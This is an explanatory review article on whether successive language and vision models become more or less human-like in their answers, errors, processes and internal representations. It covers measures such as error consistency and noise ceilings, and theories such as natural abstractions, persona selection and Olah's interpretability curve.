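# Whether successive AI models become more or less like humans in how they think

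## What it means for a model to resemble a human mind

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba release new ones every few months. Psychologists and computer scientists give these programs the tests they give to people, including reasoning puzzles, gambles, moral dilemmas and judgements of which objects are most alike. Vision researchers had already done the same with programs that name the object in a photograph. By giving successive models the same test, researchers can examine whether the newer models' answers, errors and ways of working are more or less like people's than those of the older models.

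*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the findings on how closely models resemble people "strikingly mixed". Some of this is disagreement about facts, but much of it arises because researchers measure different things under the same name. Many papers use the term "behavioral alignment", but in AI safety "alignment" usually means conformity to human intentions and values. The term *human similarity* avoids this confusion and refers to how closely a model matches people on a stated measure.

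### From base model to assistant

Developers make a language model in two stages. In the first, a neural network (a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, sometimes many billions of them) works through an enormous body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next piece, usually a word or part of one. The training procedure adjusts the parameters to lower a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the piece that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. The result is a *base model*, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may add a second question, because in some text, such as exam papers, one question follows another.

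Developers turn a base model into a product through *post-training*. They train it further on examples of instructions and good replies, on people's ratings of alternative answers, and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Developers mainly use checkable problems to create *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. ChatGPT and Claude are post-trained models, and most people have never used any other kind.

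A base model is trained to predict what a person would have written next, mistakes included, whereas post-training rewards answers that a user or a checker would approve. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of model on Psych-201, a large collection of transcripts from psychology experiments. In Alibaba's Qwen family, newer base models predicted people's responses better, but the gap between each base model and its instruction-trained version widened. The question of whether "the new Qwen" is more human-like therefore can't be answered without specifying the base or the instruction-trained version.

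A *generation* is a model or model family that succeeds an earlier one from the same developer. Size, training data and training method usually all change at once, so comparing two generations doesn't show which change caused a difference between them. Wu and colleagues tested 50 models on 258 experiments from cognitive science. Newer models matched people better, but newer models also tend to be larger. Among models with openly published parameters, with size held constant, release date had no reliable association with the match on text or image experiments, and only a small positive one on video.

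### Four levels of comparison

The coarsest comparison is between scores. Suppose a person and a model each answer ten questions, and the person misses questions 3 and 7 while the model misses 1 and 10. Both score 80%, but they share no errors. With ten questions, this could easily be luck. With a thousand questions and 200 errors each, two test-takers who erred independently would share about 40 errors by chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000). If the person and the model shared none, the model would be failing only on questions the person answered correctly, even though their scores were identical.

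To judge how closely a model resembles people, researchers can compare their patterns of answers and errors item by item. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced a statistic for this, error consistency, which measures how much more often two systems succeed or fail on the same items than their accuracies alone would predict. The specific wrong answer also matters. People who get the capital of Australia wrong usually say Sydney, so a model that says Perth is just as wrong but hasn't made a human-like error. Many psychology experiments have no correct answers at all. For example, no official figure exists for how much blame each person deserves when several contribute to an accident, but researchers can still test whether a model assigns blame in the same pattern as people do.

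*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested vision models on silhouettes of objects and compared each model's answer with both the true object and the most common answer among ten human observers. A model's accuracy at naming the object did not reliably indicate how well it agreed with people.

A model can also resemble a human mind in the process that produces its answers, but that process is hard to infer from the answers alone. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two standard methods for sorting a list. Quicksort picks an element and divides the others into smaller and larger ones, while Mergesort splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. Both always produce the same sorted list, so the output doesn't reveal which method was used. Similarly, if a model and a person make different errors, that is evidence against a shared strategy, but matching errors don't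 establish whether they share one.

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, put this in terms that the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn introduced four decades ago. Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs. For Pylyshyn, *strong* equivalence also requires the same step-by-step procedure running on the same basic operations. Richardson and colleagues consider this too strict for comparing brains with computers, so they instead require a match on broader features of the activity, such as trial and revision. Their example of weak equivalence is Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts choices well, but it often still fits them when experimenters remove the task instructions or make them misleading, whereas a person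 given no instructions would not know what to do.

Richardson and colleagues regard the steps a model writes out as at best a partial and unreliable record of the computation behind its answer. Asking for an explanation can still be informative. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examines the rules that models and people state for abstract puzzles, along with the accuracy of their solutions, and rejects the assumption that high accuracy shows that the solver grasped the abstractions the puzzle designers had in mind.

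The remaining level is *internal representations*. A network converts an image or a sentence into long lists of numbers, which researchers can compare with recordings from brains or with people's judgements of similarity. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) describes the usual procedure for vision. Researchers record neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, while the animal looks at pictures. They use some of the recordings to fit a linear formula that predicts the neurons' responses from the activity of the network's units, then test the formula on the rest. Accurate predictions show that the network carries similar information in a similar form, but not whether it uses that information the way the animal does.

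### Convergence, divergence, and a rise followed by a fall

*Convergence* means that similarity to humans on a stated measure increases over successive models, and *divergence* means that it decreases. Each term applies only to the measure stated, so a model family can converge with people in its answers and diverge from them in its representations.

A trend can also reverse. In the vision results that Linsley and colleagues review, networks that recognized objects better also predicted monkey neurons better, until accuracy reached about 70% on ImageNet, a standard test of naming objects in photographs. The best networks at that point explained roughly half of the variation in the neural responses. As accuracy rose further, the match declined. Researchers who studied only the weaker networks would have found convergence, and those who studied only the stronger ones would have found divergence.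 A straight line fitted to all the networks might have shown little overall trend. These results track accuracy rather than time, but newer networks did not always match the neurons better either. EVA-02, a 2023 network with accuracy above the human level, matched them about as well as MobileNetV3 from 2019.

### The noise ceiling

People disagree with each other, and the same person may answer differently next week, which limits how well any model can predict their answers. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question and 70 say yes. A model that sees only the question can do no better than guess "yes" for everyone, which is right 70% of the time. This best possible score is called the *noise ceiling*. A model that gets 63% right over many such questions has reached nine tenths of the ceiling. On questions where 95 people in 100 agree, 63% would be a poor result because the ceiling is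 95%.

For averaged answers, researchers often estimate the ceiling by comparing one half of the participants with the other. Wu and colleagues randomly split the participants in each experiment in half, measured how well the two halves' average answers matched, repeated this 100 times and corrected for the halves' smaller size. Their measure is R², the squared correlation between two sets of average answers, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

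| Type of experiment | Human reference (R²) | Best model (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Images | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Video | 0.92 | 0.43 |

Without the middle column, a reader might put the 0.59 down to unruly participants. With it, most of the shortfall belongs to the models.

Some studies use a different reference, the average agreement between pairs of people. A model can exceed this figure by siding with the majority, so it is not strictly a ceiling. In the 70–30 example, two people picked at random agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while the model that always says "yes" agrees with a random person 70% of the time. A claim that some model agrees with people "better than people do" may mean only that the model gives the most common answer.

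### Behaving like a person and predicting one

A psychologist can predict that most people will fall for a trick question without falling for it herself. Language models can likewise predict human mistakes without making them. The distinction between predicting human thinking and sharing it is easy to overlook because the same model can either predict how people will answer a question or answer it itself, depending on the prompt.

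In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told a model the chance that a biased coin would land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities that the model assigned to "H" and "T" as its next word did not match the stated odds. The match was much closer when the model described the distribution in words or wrote out 30 flips in a row. They then asked models to answer opinion surveys as groups such as Democrats or Republicans, and scored the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the group's (0 for identical, 1 for no overlap). GPT-4 scored 0.229 when it described the group's answers as percentages, and 0.550 when the score came from its next-word probabilities. Treating every answer as equally likely would have scored 0.363, which is worse than GPT-4's percentages but better than its next-word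 probabilities. Meister and colleagues call this difference between how well a model describes a distribution and how well it samples from it the *knowledge-to-simulation gap*.

Newer models can still be better at describing how people behave than at behaving like them. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave models the rules of economic games, such as dividing money with a stranger, and asked for an opening move. The moves of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 24.9 from the human distribution, on a scale where chance variation among people alone produces a distance of about 2. When the model was asked to describe how people would play, the distance fell to 6.5. Centaur's moves were closer to the human distribution (16.9) than its descriptions were (32.3). Across nine tasks, the leading general-purpose models reproduced only 53% to 70% of the spread in human responses, compared with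 93% for Centaur. From one generation to the next, models could well get better at describing people while behaving less like them.

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) points out that a model can match the spread of answers in a population perfectly without behaving like any person in it. If 70% of a population favours a tax and 70% opposes a road, a model can reproduce both figures by drawing each answer separately at random. But real people's opinions on different issues are correlated, and separate draws lose those correlations.

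### Why the resemblance matters

Researchers already use language models in place of human participants to try out a survey or experiment before paying for the real one. Binz and colleagues suggest that models could also be used to train psychiatrists on simulated patients and to anticipate how the public will respond to a policy. These uses require different kinds of similarity. A model that predicts people well is enough for forecasting an average, but a simulated population also needs to vary as much as a human one. If its responses have only half the normal spread, people will appear to agree more than they do.

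Similarity also affects whether users can anticipate a model's failures. People assume that an accountant who handles complicated tax returns can also add up a column of figures. This inference works because people who can do the harder task can usually do the easier one. Linsley and colleagues note that current models stumble on problems that look trivial to people while excelling at complex ones, which makes success on a hard task weaker evidence that a model can do easy ones. If later models failed where people fail, users would know better when to check the models' work.

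*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two opposite mistakes. Anthropomorphism is reading human motives and tendencies into a model's fluent output too readily. "Anthropodenial", a word from the primatologist Frans de Waal, is dismissing a capacity because it does not appear in a recognisably human form. A careless test can lead to either mistake. A confusingly worded question may make a child fail a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs, and the format of a prompt may make a model fail. People in experiments also often get instructions and practice trials, while models sometimes get neither. A chatbot can give the same apology as a person, but neither that similarity nor the fact that the chatbot runs on silicon settles whether anything like regret produced the apology.

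## Reasons to expect later models to be more human-like, or less

Developers train language models to predict text and then to give useful answers, not to think like people, so any resemblance to human thought is a by-product. Researchers have variously argued that further training will increase this resemblance, reduce it, or increase it up to a point and then reduce it. Some of these arguments are about a model's answers, and others are about its concepts or how it reaches those answers, so two arguments with opposite conclusions can both be right.

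### Human text and a shared world

The simplest reason to expect later models to be more human-like is that people wrote most of the training text. Training loss measures how poorly a base model predicts that text, so a model with lower loss matches human writing more closely, including its mistakes and prejudices. But the network may not compute its probabilities the way a person composes a sentence, and the match may not last through post-training.

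John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, gives a reason to expect AI systems to share some human concepts even if they were not trained on text. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) uses the example of balls bouncing around in a closed box. Tiny uncertainties about each ball grow with every collision, until an observer knows nothing useful about individual positions and speeds. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. Anyone who wants to predict how the balls affect something far away will therefore use those three quantities, because no other information lasts.

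The *natural abstraction hypothesis* extends this to everyday things, such as trees and cars. Wentworth splits it into three claims: for most physical systems, a short summary holds everything that matters at a distance; these summaries are the concepts people already use; and many different kinds of learning system will arrive at roughly the same ones. To test the first two claims, he proposes simulating a system in fine detail, calculating which information survives at a distance, and checking whether it is compact and whether a person would recognise it. To test the third, researchers would train networks in a simulated world whose abstractions they know, then look for those abstractions inside the networks. The tools for these tests did not exist in 2021, so the post gives a research plan but no results.

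If Wentworth is right, a more accurate model of the world should have more human concepts, and networks of different designs should come to resemble both people and each other. The Platonic representation hypothesis makes a related claim about neural networks. But useful concepts may not be human ones. One commenter under Wentworth's post distinguished "useful" abstractions from "unique" ones, arguing that if several different sets of concepts predict the world equally well, a model can learn a good set that isn't ours. As evidence, the commenter cited competing scientific schools, which use different concepts to describe the same phenomena. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth describes the opposing view that the concepts inside AI systems only become more alien as the systems become more powerful.

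### The character that post-training selects

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training produces a human-like character, even though it rewards approved answers over typical ones and so seems likely to make models less like humans. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, a base model has to keep track of what each of them wants and believes. By the end of pre-training, it can simulate a huge range of characters, or *personas*. Post-training then selects and refines one of these, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. Marks and colleagues think the network can fit the new training more easily by adapting a character it can already simulate than by building a new kind of agent from nothing.

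Marks and colleagues take some of their evidence from ordinary conversations. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". They also cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to how much a character resembles an AI assistant. The Assistant is at one extreme, close to helpful human professionals. The same direction exists in the base models, before post-training.

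Persona selection could be compatible with the finding of Binz and colleagues that post-training makes models worse at predicting people's responses. Post-training could select one human-like character, such as a helpful professional, and still make the model a worse match for the thousands of different people who take part in psychology experiments.

Mistakes that no person would make are harder to reconcile with the theory that models play human-like characters. Language models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and have miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, first worked out that it was, then answered no, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the limits of the underlying network, just as an author who thinks water boils at 50°C will write characters who think so too, however clever she means them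 to be. This explanation is plausible for letter counting, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any strange answer could be a failed performance of a human-like character. It can still be tested, because if lack of capability causes the strange mistakes, they should become rarer as models improve.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their account will hold for later models. Much larger-scale post-training would give a network more opportunity to learn behaviour that belongs to no character. They saw no sign that the account fit models less well during 2025, when developers substantially scaled up post-training, but this is an impression, not a measurement. Newer models also learn from text about older chatbots, so the Assistant may increasingly draw on earlier AI systems. This could make a model more like a chatbot without making it more like a person.

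### What prediction and results reward

One argument that later models will be less human-like also starts from their training on human text. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) points out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can require more knowledge than writing it. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that produce it when multiplied. The page's author could choose two primes and multiply them, which is easy. A system that sees the product first must factor it to predict the primes, which is extremely hard. Similarly, scientists who write up an experiment already know the result, while a predictor has to anticipate it. An author may spend days revising an essay, but the network must predict each word in a fixed number of steps.

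Predicting mistakes also requires knowing the writer well enough to tell which error comes next. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if these models ended up thinking the way humans do, because predicting text is different from being human, and harder.

One commenter under the post disputed the last step, replying that brains are predictors too. The commenter argued that perfectly predicting the light that falls on a retina would be about as hard as perfectly predicting the internet. Yudkowsky answered that he was arguing against the belief that a system trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it, not ranking perfect versions of the two tasks. Like the commenter, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, holds that people are predictors of their next sensation at the level where AI systems are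 predictors of the next word.

The argument gives strong reason to think that models can exceed human ability, and they already outperform people at guessing the next word. It gives weaker reason to think that models will think differently from people, because a task can demand more than human ability without demanding a different method. It also doesn't imply that the text a base model writes will be unusual, since a model that is better at predicting human errors will produce more convincing human errors when it generates text.

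Training on outcomes for checkable problems strengthens whatever steps led to a correct answer, whether or not a person would have taken them, so it doesn't reward resemblance to people. As Marks and colleagues note, networks that began with random parameters and saw no human games have reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go. Reasoning models, by contrast, start from human text, so how human-like they remain depends a good deal on how much the later training adds. The evidence that Marks and colleagues cite on this is mixed. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggled to learn new encryption schemes that were uncommon in their original training text, while Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire abilities from scratch.

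### Human limits

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) attributes the particular character of human thought to people's limited time, computation and communication. A person lives for less than a million hours and must learn everything in that time. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 2020 language model, on more than 400 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Counting each token as a word, saying that much aloud at 150 words a minute would take over 5,000 years without a break. Griffiths infers that people need strong built-in expectations about the world to learn from so few examples, while developers can often just give a model more data.

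Limited computation explains why people break problems into parts. A computer can solve a Rubik's cube from any position in at most 20 moves by looking up the shortest path in a huge table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and work through subgoals, such as completing one side first, and the whole method fits in a short booklet. A system with enough computation can plan to the end without subgoals. People also can't copy the contents of one brain into another, so they rely on language, teaching and writing, whereas one machine can transfer what it has learned directly to another.

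If human ways of thinking reflect limits on data and computation, models should become less human-like as developers give them more of both. But Griffiths expects a system to behave more like a person when it faces human constraints, such as having to adapt quickly to a new user. Language models may also think in human-like ways because their training text records the methods of people, who do have these limits. A model trained on instructions for solving a Rubik's Cube one side at a time may use that method, even if it could solve the cube without the subgoals.

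### Go and chess

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports an early direct comparison between learning from people and learning from results. It introduced DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which starts with random play and learns only from games against itself. For each position, AlphaGo Zero's network gives every legal move a probability and estimates who will win. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and usually finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search selected and the winner of the game, and the cycle repeats.

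Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on records of expert human games. It predicted professional players' moves better than the self-taught system did, but the self-taught system played better, overtaking it within the first 24 hours of training. Because the two networks had the same design, the difference came from what each one learned from. Two generations of a commercial model rarely differ in only that respect.

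The result partly supports the argument from outcomes. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that human players had worked out over centuries, as one would expect if the game itself favours certain solutions. But it was late to master the ladder, a long chasing sequence that is among the first things human beginners learn. Griffiths notes that Go experts have called the moves of such systems alien. He suggests this is because a move can slightly improve the chance of winning many turns later without serving any goal that a person could name.

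Chess allows a finer comparison, because websites record millions of games by players at every level. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether chess programs could predict the move a person would make. They sorted games into nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, and drew 10,000 games from each. They excluded openings, which many players memorise, and moves made with under 30 seconds left. About 500,000 positions remained in each band.

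Stockfish, a traditional chess program that searches through possible continuations, can play at different strengths depending on how far ahead it looks. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested 15 versions and found that the strongest were the best at predicting the moves of human players at almost every level, including players they would easily beat. Leela, an open-source program built on the design of AlphaGo Zero's successor AlphaZero, predicted human moves better than Stockfish did, but its accuracy was about the same for weak and strong players.

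So over this range, stronger versions of Stockfish matched people's moves more closely, probably because even weak players find many good moves and a stronger program finds more of them. This is little evidence that programs and people make the same errors. The Go result was the reverse, with the stronger player predicting people's moves less well. However, the Stockfish versions varied in how far they searched, while the Go networks varied in what they learned from.

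McIlroy-Young and colleagues then built Maia, which has a network much like Leela's but learns from human games. Maia does not search, and its network also receives the preceding moves. They trained nine versions, one for each rating band, and each version did best on players near the level it had trained on. Maia predicted human moves much more accurately than either of the other programs. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with a single one covering all levels, and its creators report that it equals or beats every earlier model at each level. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia predicts a player's move without explicitly modelling the thinking that led to it.

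Maia also shows that developers can make a model more human-like by training for it. Whether later general-purpose models become more human-like therefore depends partly on what developers reward, as well as on how capable the models become.

### A rise followed by a fall

Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, has sketched a curve that suggests models may become more human-like up to a point, then less so. It relates how powerful a model is to how easily people can understand its internals. Evan Hubinger (2019) describes the curve in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, but warns that the account is his own interpretation of what Olah believes. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. Stronger models have clearer concepts. Olah's example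 is the image-recognition network InceptionV1, which is more advanced than the older AlexNet and easier to interpret. He expects the trend to reverse at about human-level performance, as models move on to concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien".

The curve shows how easy models are to understand, which can differ from how human-like they are. A formula that predicts house prices from floor area is easy to understand but nothing like a mind, so the left end of the curve isn't evidence about human similarity. The later rise and fall are relevant because Olah explains them as models approaching human concepts and then moving away from them. In the vision networks that Linsley and colleagues reviewed, the match with monkey neurons also rose and then fell, although that is a different measure.

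The curve makes a risky prediction because it specifies where the trend should reverse. That point is hard to locate for language models, which can exceed most people at mathematics while falling short of them at some visual puzzles. The idea also assumes that concepts improve along a single line, so a system must pass through human concepts to reach better ones. If concepts can differ in many ways at once, a model might go from muddled concepts to alien ones without ever coming close to ours.

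### Resemblance only on the surface

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc accept that larger models produce more human-like output but deny that their internal processes come any closer to human ones. They describe text generation as a walk through a network of possible words, in which the model picks each step according to learned probabilities. More data and parameters make these probabilities more accurate, but in their view the basic operation stays the same, and nothing in it tracks whether a statement is true.

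Quattrociocchi and colleagues base their claim about scale more on the design of language models than on measurements of successive ones. But two networks can have the same design and produce the same kind of output while their parameters carry out very different computations. Marks and colleagues point out that a network has to capture something of the method of multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 correctly. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether larger networks use more human-like methods. One of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' examples also makes an unequal comparison. They say that a model given a transcript may miss sarcasm that people would hear in the speaker's voice, but a person reading the same transcript wouldn't hear the voice either.

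They are right that better-matching answers can't settle the matter, and a finding about dates shows how hard it is to choose between explanations. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 language models to rate how similar pairs of years are, using every year from 1525 to 2524. Larger models tended to treat the years around the present as distinct and those far away as much alike. This resembles the Weber–Fechner law, which says that people notice a fixed difference less as the quantities grow larger. To fit the pattern for two past years *i* and *j*, Li and colleagues used the distance

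|log(2025 − *i*) − log(2025 − *j*)|

With natural logarithms, 2015 and 2005 are 0.69 apart, while 1625 and 1615, also separated by ten years, are only 0.02 apart. In most models this formula predicted the ratings better than the alternatives, which treated the years as plain numbers or as strings of digits. Li and colleagues also found units inside the networks whose activity followed a similar logarithmic curve, and the fit was closer in larger models.

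The units are evidence that the resemblance is not entirely superficial. But when Li and colleagues examined separate programs that turn text into lists of numbers, they found that the training text seems to have a similar uneven structure. The models may have absorbed the pattern from human writing, or they may have arrived at an efficient code that brains also use. Li and colleagues think both contributed, but say other models could represent the world in ways people can't intuitively understand. They compared models of different sizes, mostly within two families, so the trend they found is across model sizes, not successive generations.

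### Observations that would separate the views

| Observation across successive models | What it would support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models increasingly give people's specific wrong answers, on the same items, beyond what accuracy alone would produce | Convergence in behaviour | Neither better performance nor luck would produce this |
| Networks that never saw human text or labels develop human categories, and better networks do so more | Natural abstraction | The shared world is the only common influence |
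| Assistants' bizarre mistakes fade, and the mistakes that remain are ones a person might make | Persona selection | Limits on capability no longer distort the character |
| With more training on outcomes, models solve more problems by steps that people would not take | Divergence through outcome training | The reward depends on the result alone |
| With more computation, models rely less on subgoals | Griffiths's account of human limits | Subgoals save computation that the model no longer needs to save |
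| On one fixed measure, similarity rises, peaks near human performance and then falls | Olah's curve | A steady trend in either direction would count against it |
| Answers match people's more closely, but the match fails when experimenters change the task in ways that people handle easily | Surface resemblance | A shared process should survive the change |
| Base models give more probability to human writing, mistakes included | Neither convergence nor divergence in thinking | An imitator and a superhuman predictor would both improve |
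| A model's average score reaches the human average | Neither | The two may fail on entirely different items |
| Models agree with people more because both now answer almost everything correctly | Neither | Too few errors remain to compare |
| Larger models treat distant years as more alike | Neither | Human text and an efficient code could each produce the pattern |

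## Recognising images: errors, features and neurons

Image recognition has the longest record of successive models that researchers have compared with people. The record begins with AlexNet, the neural network whose surprise win in a 2012 contest set off the current wave of AI. The contest used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and many later networks learned from the same photographs. Researchers can therefore rank networks by their accuracy on ImageNet and check whether the more accurate ones make the errors people make, rely on the parts of a picture people rely on, and respond to pictures as neurons in a monkey's brain do.

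### How error consistency depends on accuracy

Error consistency, written κ (the Greek letter kappa), is a 1960 formula for agreement between two observers, which Geirhos and colleagues applied to right and wrong answers. The observed agreement is the share of images on which both observers were right or both were wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, chance alone produces

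expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The first term is the probability that both are right, and the second is the probability that both are wrong. Then

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

κ is 1 when the two observers err on exactly the same images, 0 when their errors overlap as much as chance would produce, and negative when they overlap less than that.

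Subtracting the expected agreement doesn't remove every effect of accuracy. Suppose a person classifies 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, a model classifies 990 correctly, and the person also missed all ten that the model missed. The two are both right or both wrong on 910 photographs, and chance would produce 892. κ is therefore (0.910 − 0.892) / (1 − 0.892), or about 0.17. No model with 99% accuracy can score higher against this person, because the person makes at least 90 errors that the model doesn't.

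| Model's accuracy | Highest possible κ with a person who scores 90% |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.64 |
| 97% | 0.44 |
| 99% | 0.17 |

The highest possible κ between a model and a person rises as the model's accuracy approaches the person's, and falls once the model surpasses it. κ can therefore rise and then fall across successive models, like Olah's curve, even if the models' concepts don't change. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model's κ with people necessarily approaches 0 as its accuracy on distorted images approaches 100%.

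The fall in κ is meaningful, because a model that has stopped making most of people's mistakes does differ from them. But we can't tell from a low κ whether the model's remaining mistakes are ones people also make, as all of them are in the example. One remedy is to use pictures hard enough that people and models have similar accuracy. Another is to rescale κ between the lowest and highest values that the two accuracies allow, which *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) mentions but does not adopt. The model in the example would then get a perfect score, but it would be based on only ten errors.

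### Sixteen networks and four kinds of picture

In a 2020 study, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 standard networks trained on ImageNet. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The pictures were ordinary photographs, line drawings, black silhouettes or *cue-conflict* images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a car covered in fur.

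Whether better networks made more human-like errors depended on the kind of picture. On silhouettes, κ with people rose with a network's ImageNet accuracy, and accuracy explained about a quarter of the variation in κ. On line drawings and cue-conflict images, κ was close to zero for both old and new networks. On ordinary photographs, the more accurate networks had lower κ. This is weak evidence of divergence, because only two people took part, and they and the networks were both right about 96% of the time, leaving few errors to compare. The ceiling on κ may also have contributed to the lower κ.

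*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the low κ between people and networks at least partly to differences in accuracy. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%. Two observers with those accuracies can't have a κ above about 0.56. If the accuracy gap was similar for line drawings and cue-conflict images, it explains some of the low scores there, but it can't by itself explain a κ near zero.

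Networks agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other. The highest κ, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which belong to different families and have 121 and 18 layers. CORnet-S, which was designed to be brain-like, behaved like the other networks. It has recurrent connections, which feed activity back through the network as the brain does, and at the time it led Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they match brains and behaviour. On cue-conflict images, its κ with people was 0.066, compared with 0.068 for the ordinary network ResNet-50 and 0.080 for AlexNet. The average κ between pairs of people was 0.331, and the κ between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.711. So a network can predict neural activity unusually well and still make errors that are no more human-like than those of much older networks.

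### Larger training sets and harder pictures

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures and compared them with 85,120 responses from 90 people. People were still more accurate than the models on five sets: sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs. On these sets, a model's accuracy predicted its κ with people almost perfectly. On the other twelve, which included pictures with altered contrast, colour or orientation, the models had overtaken people, and more accurate models did not have a higher κ.

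We would expect roughly this division from the ceiling on κ, because better models were approaching human accuracy on the five sets and moving away from it on the twelve. Human accuracy also depended partly on the experimental design. Geirhos and colleagues showed each picture for only 200 milliseconds, to make the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. With more time, people might have scored higher, and models would then have overtaken them later.

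Earlier networks had always agreed with each other more than with people, but on sketches two models trained on far more data agreed with people more than with standard networks. This result is harder to explain by arithmetic. The two models were CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text from the web, and SWSL, trained on 940 million images. A large training set was not enough by itself, though. Noisy Student learned from 300 million images and was very accurate, but had a low κ with people. Its accuracy was far above people's, while CLIP's was close to theirs, so the ceiling may explain some of the difference between the two models.

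Overall, the amount of training data affected a model's errors more than its design did. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts, meaning features that match the right label in those pictures but not in general. As they predicted, two copies of one network trained on different pictures agreed less than two very different networks trained on the same pictures. If this is right, changing the training data alone may make a new generation of models more or less human-like.

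Models trained on images from the web may already have been trained on some of the older distortions, such as greyscale and low contrast. *LAION-C* (2025), which introduced a set of distorted images for testing such models, still found a κ of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the human data from the 2021 study because earlier analyses had pooled mild and severe distortions. They ranked the 65 combinations of distortion type and strength by how hard people found them. To score difficulty, they converted people's accuracies to log-odds, subtracted the average for undistorted pictures, and divided by the spread of scores on those pictures. They then used a statistical model to sort the conditions into four groups. They left out the hardest group, in which people did no better than guessing, and divided each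 model's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other under the same distortion. As well as κ, they measured how often two observers who were both wrong gave the same wrong answer.

Whether convolutional networks or vision transformers resembled people more closely depended on how badly the pictures were distorted. Convolutional networks, the older design, scan an image with small filters, while vision transformers divide it into patches and compare every patch with every other. On mildly distorted pictures, the convolutional networks were more human-like, even though the transformers were often more accurate. On severely distorted ones, the transformers were more human-like, and the convolutional networks' κ fell almost to zero for blur and random noise. An average over all the distortions would hide this reversal. Models trained on images and text together, such as CLIP,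 were the most consistently human-like, but no model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other. Ranking by human difficulty doesn't equalise the models' own accuracies, so the ceiling on κ could still account for part of the transformers' low scores on mild distortions.

Those models are several years old. *More Accurate, Less Human* tests recent commercial assistants on 80 silhouettes that ten people had also classified.

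| Model | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 72% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.1 | 81% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 0.33 |
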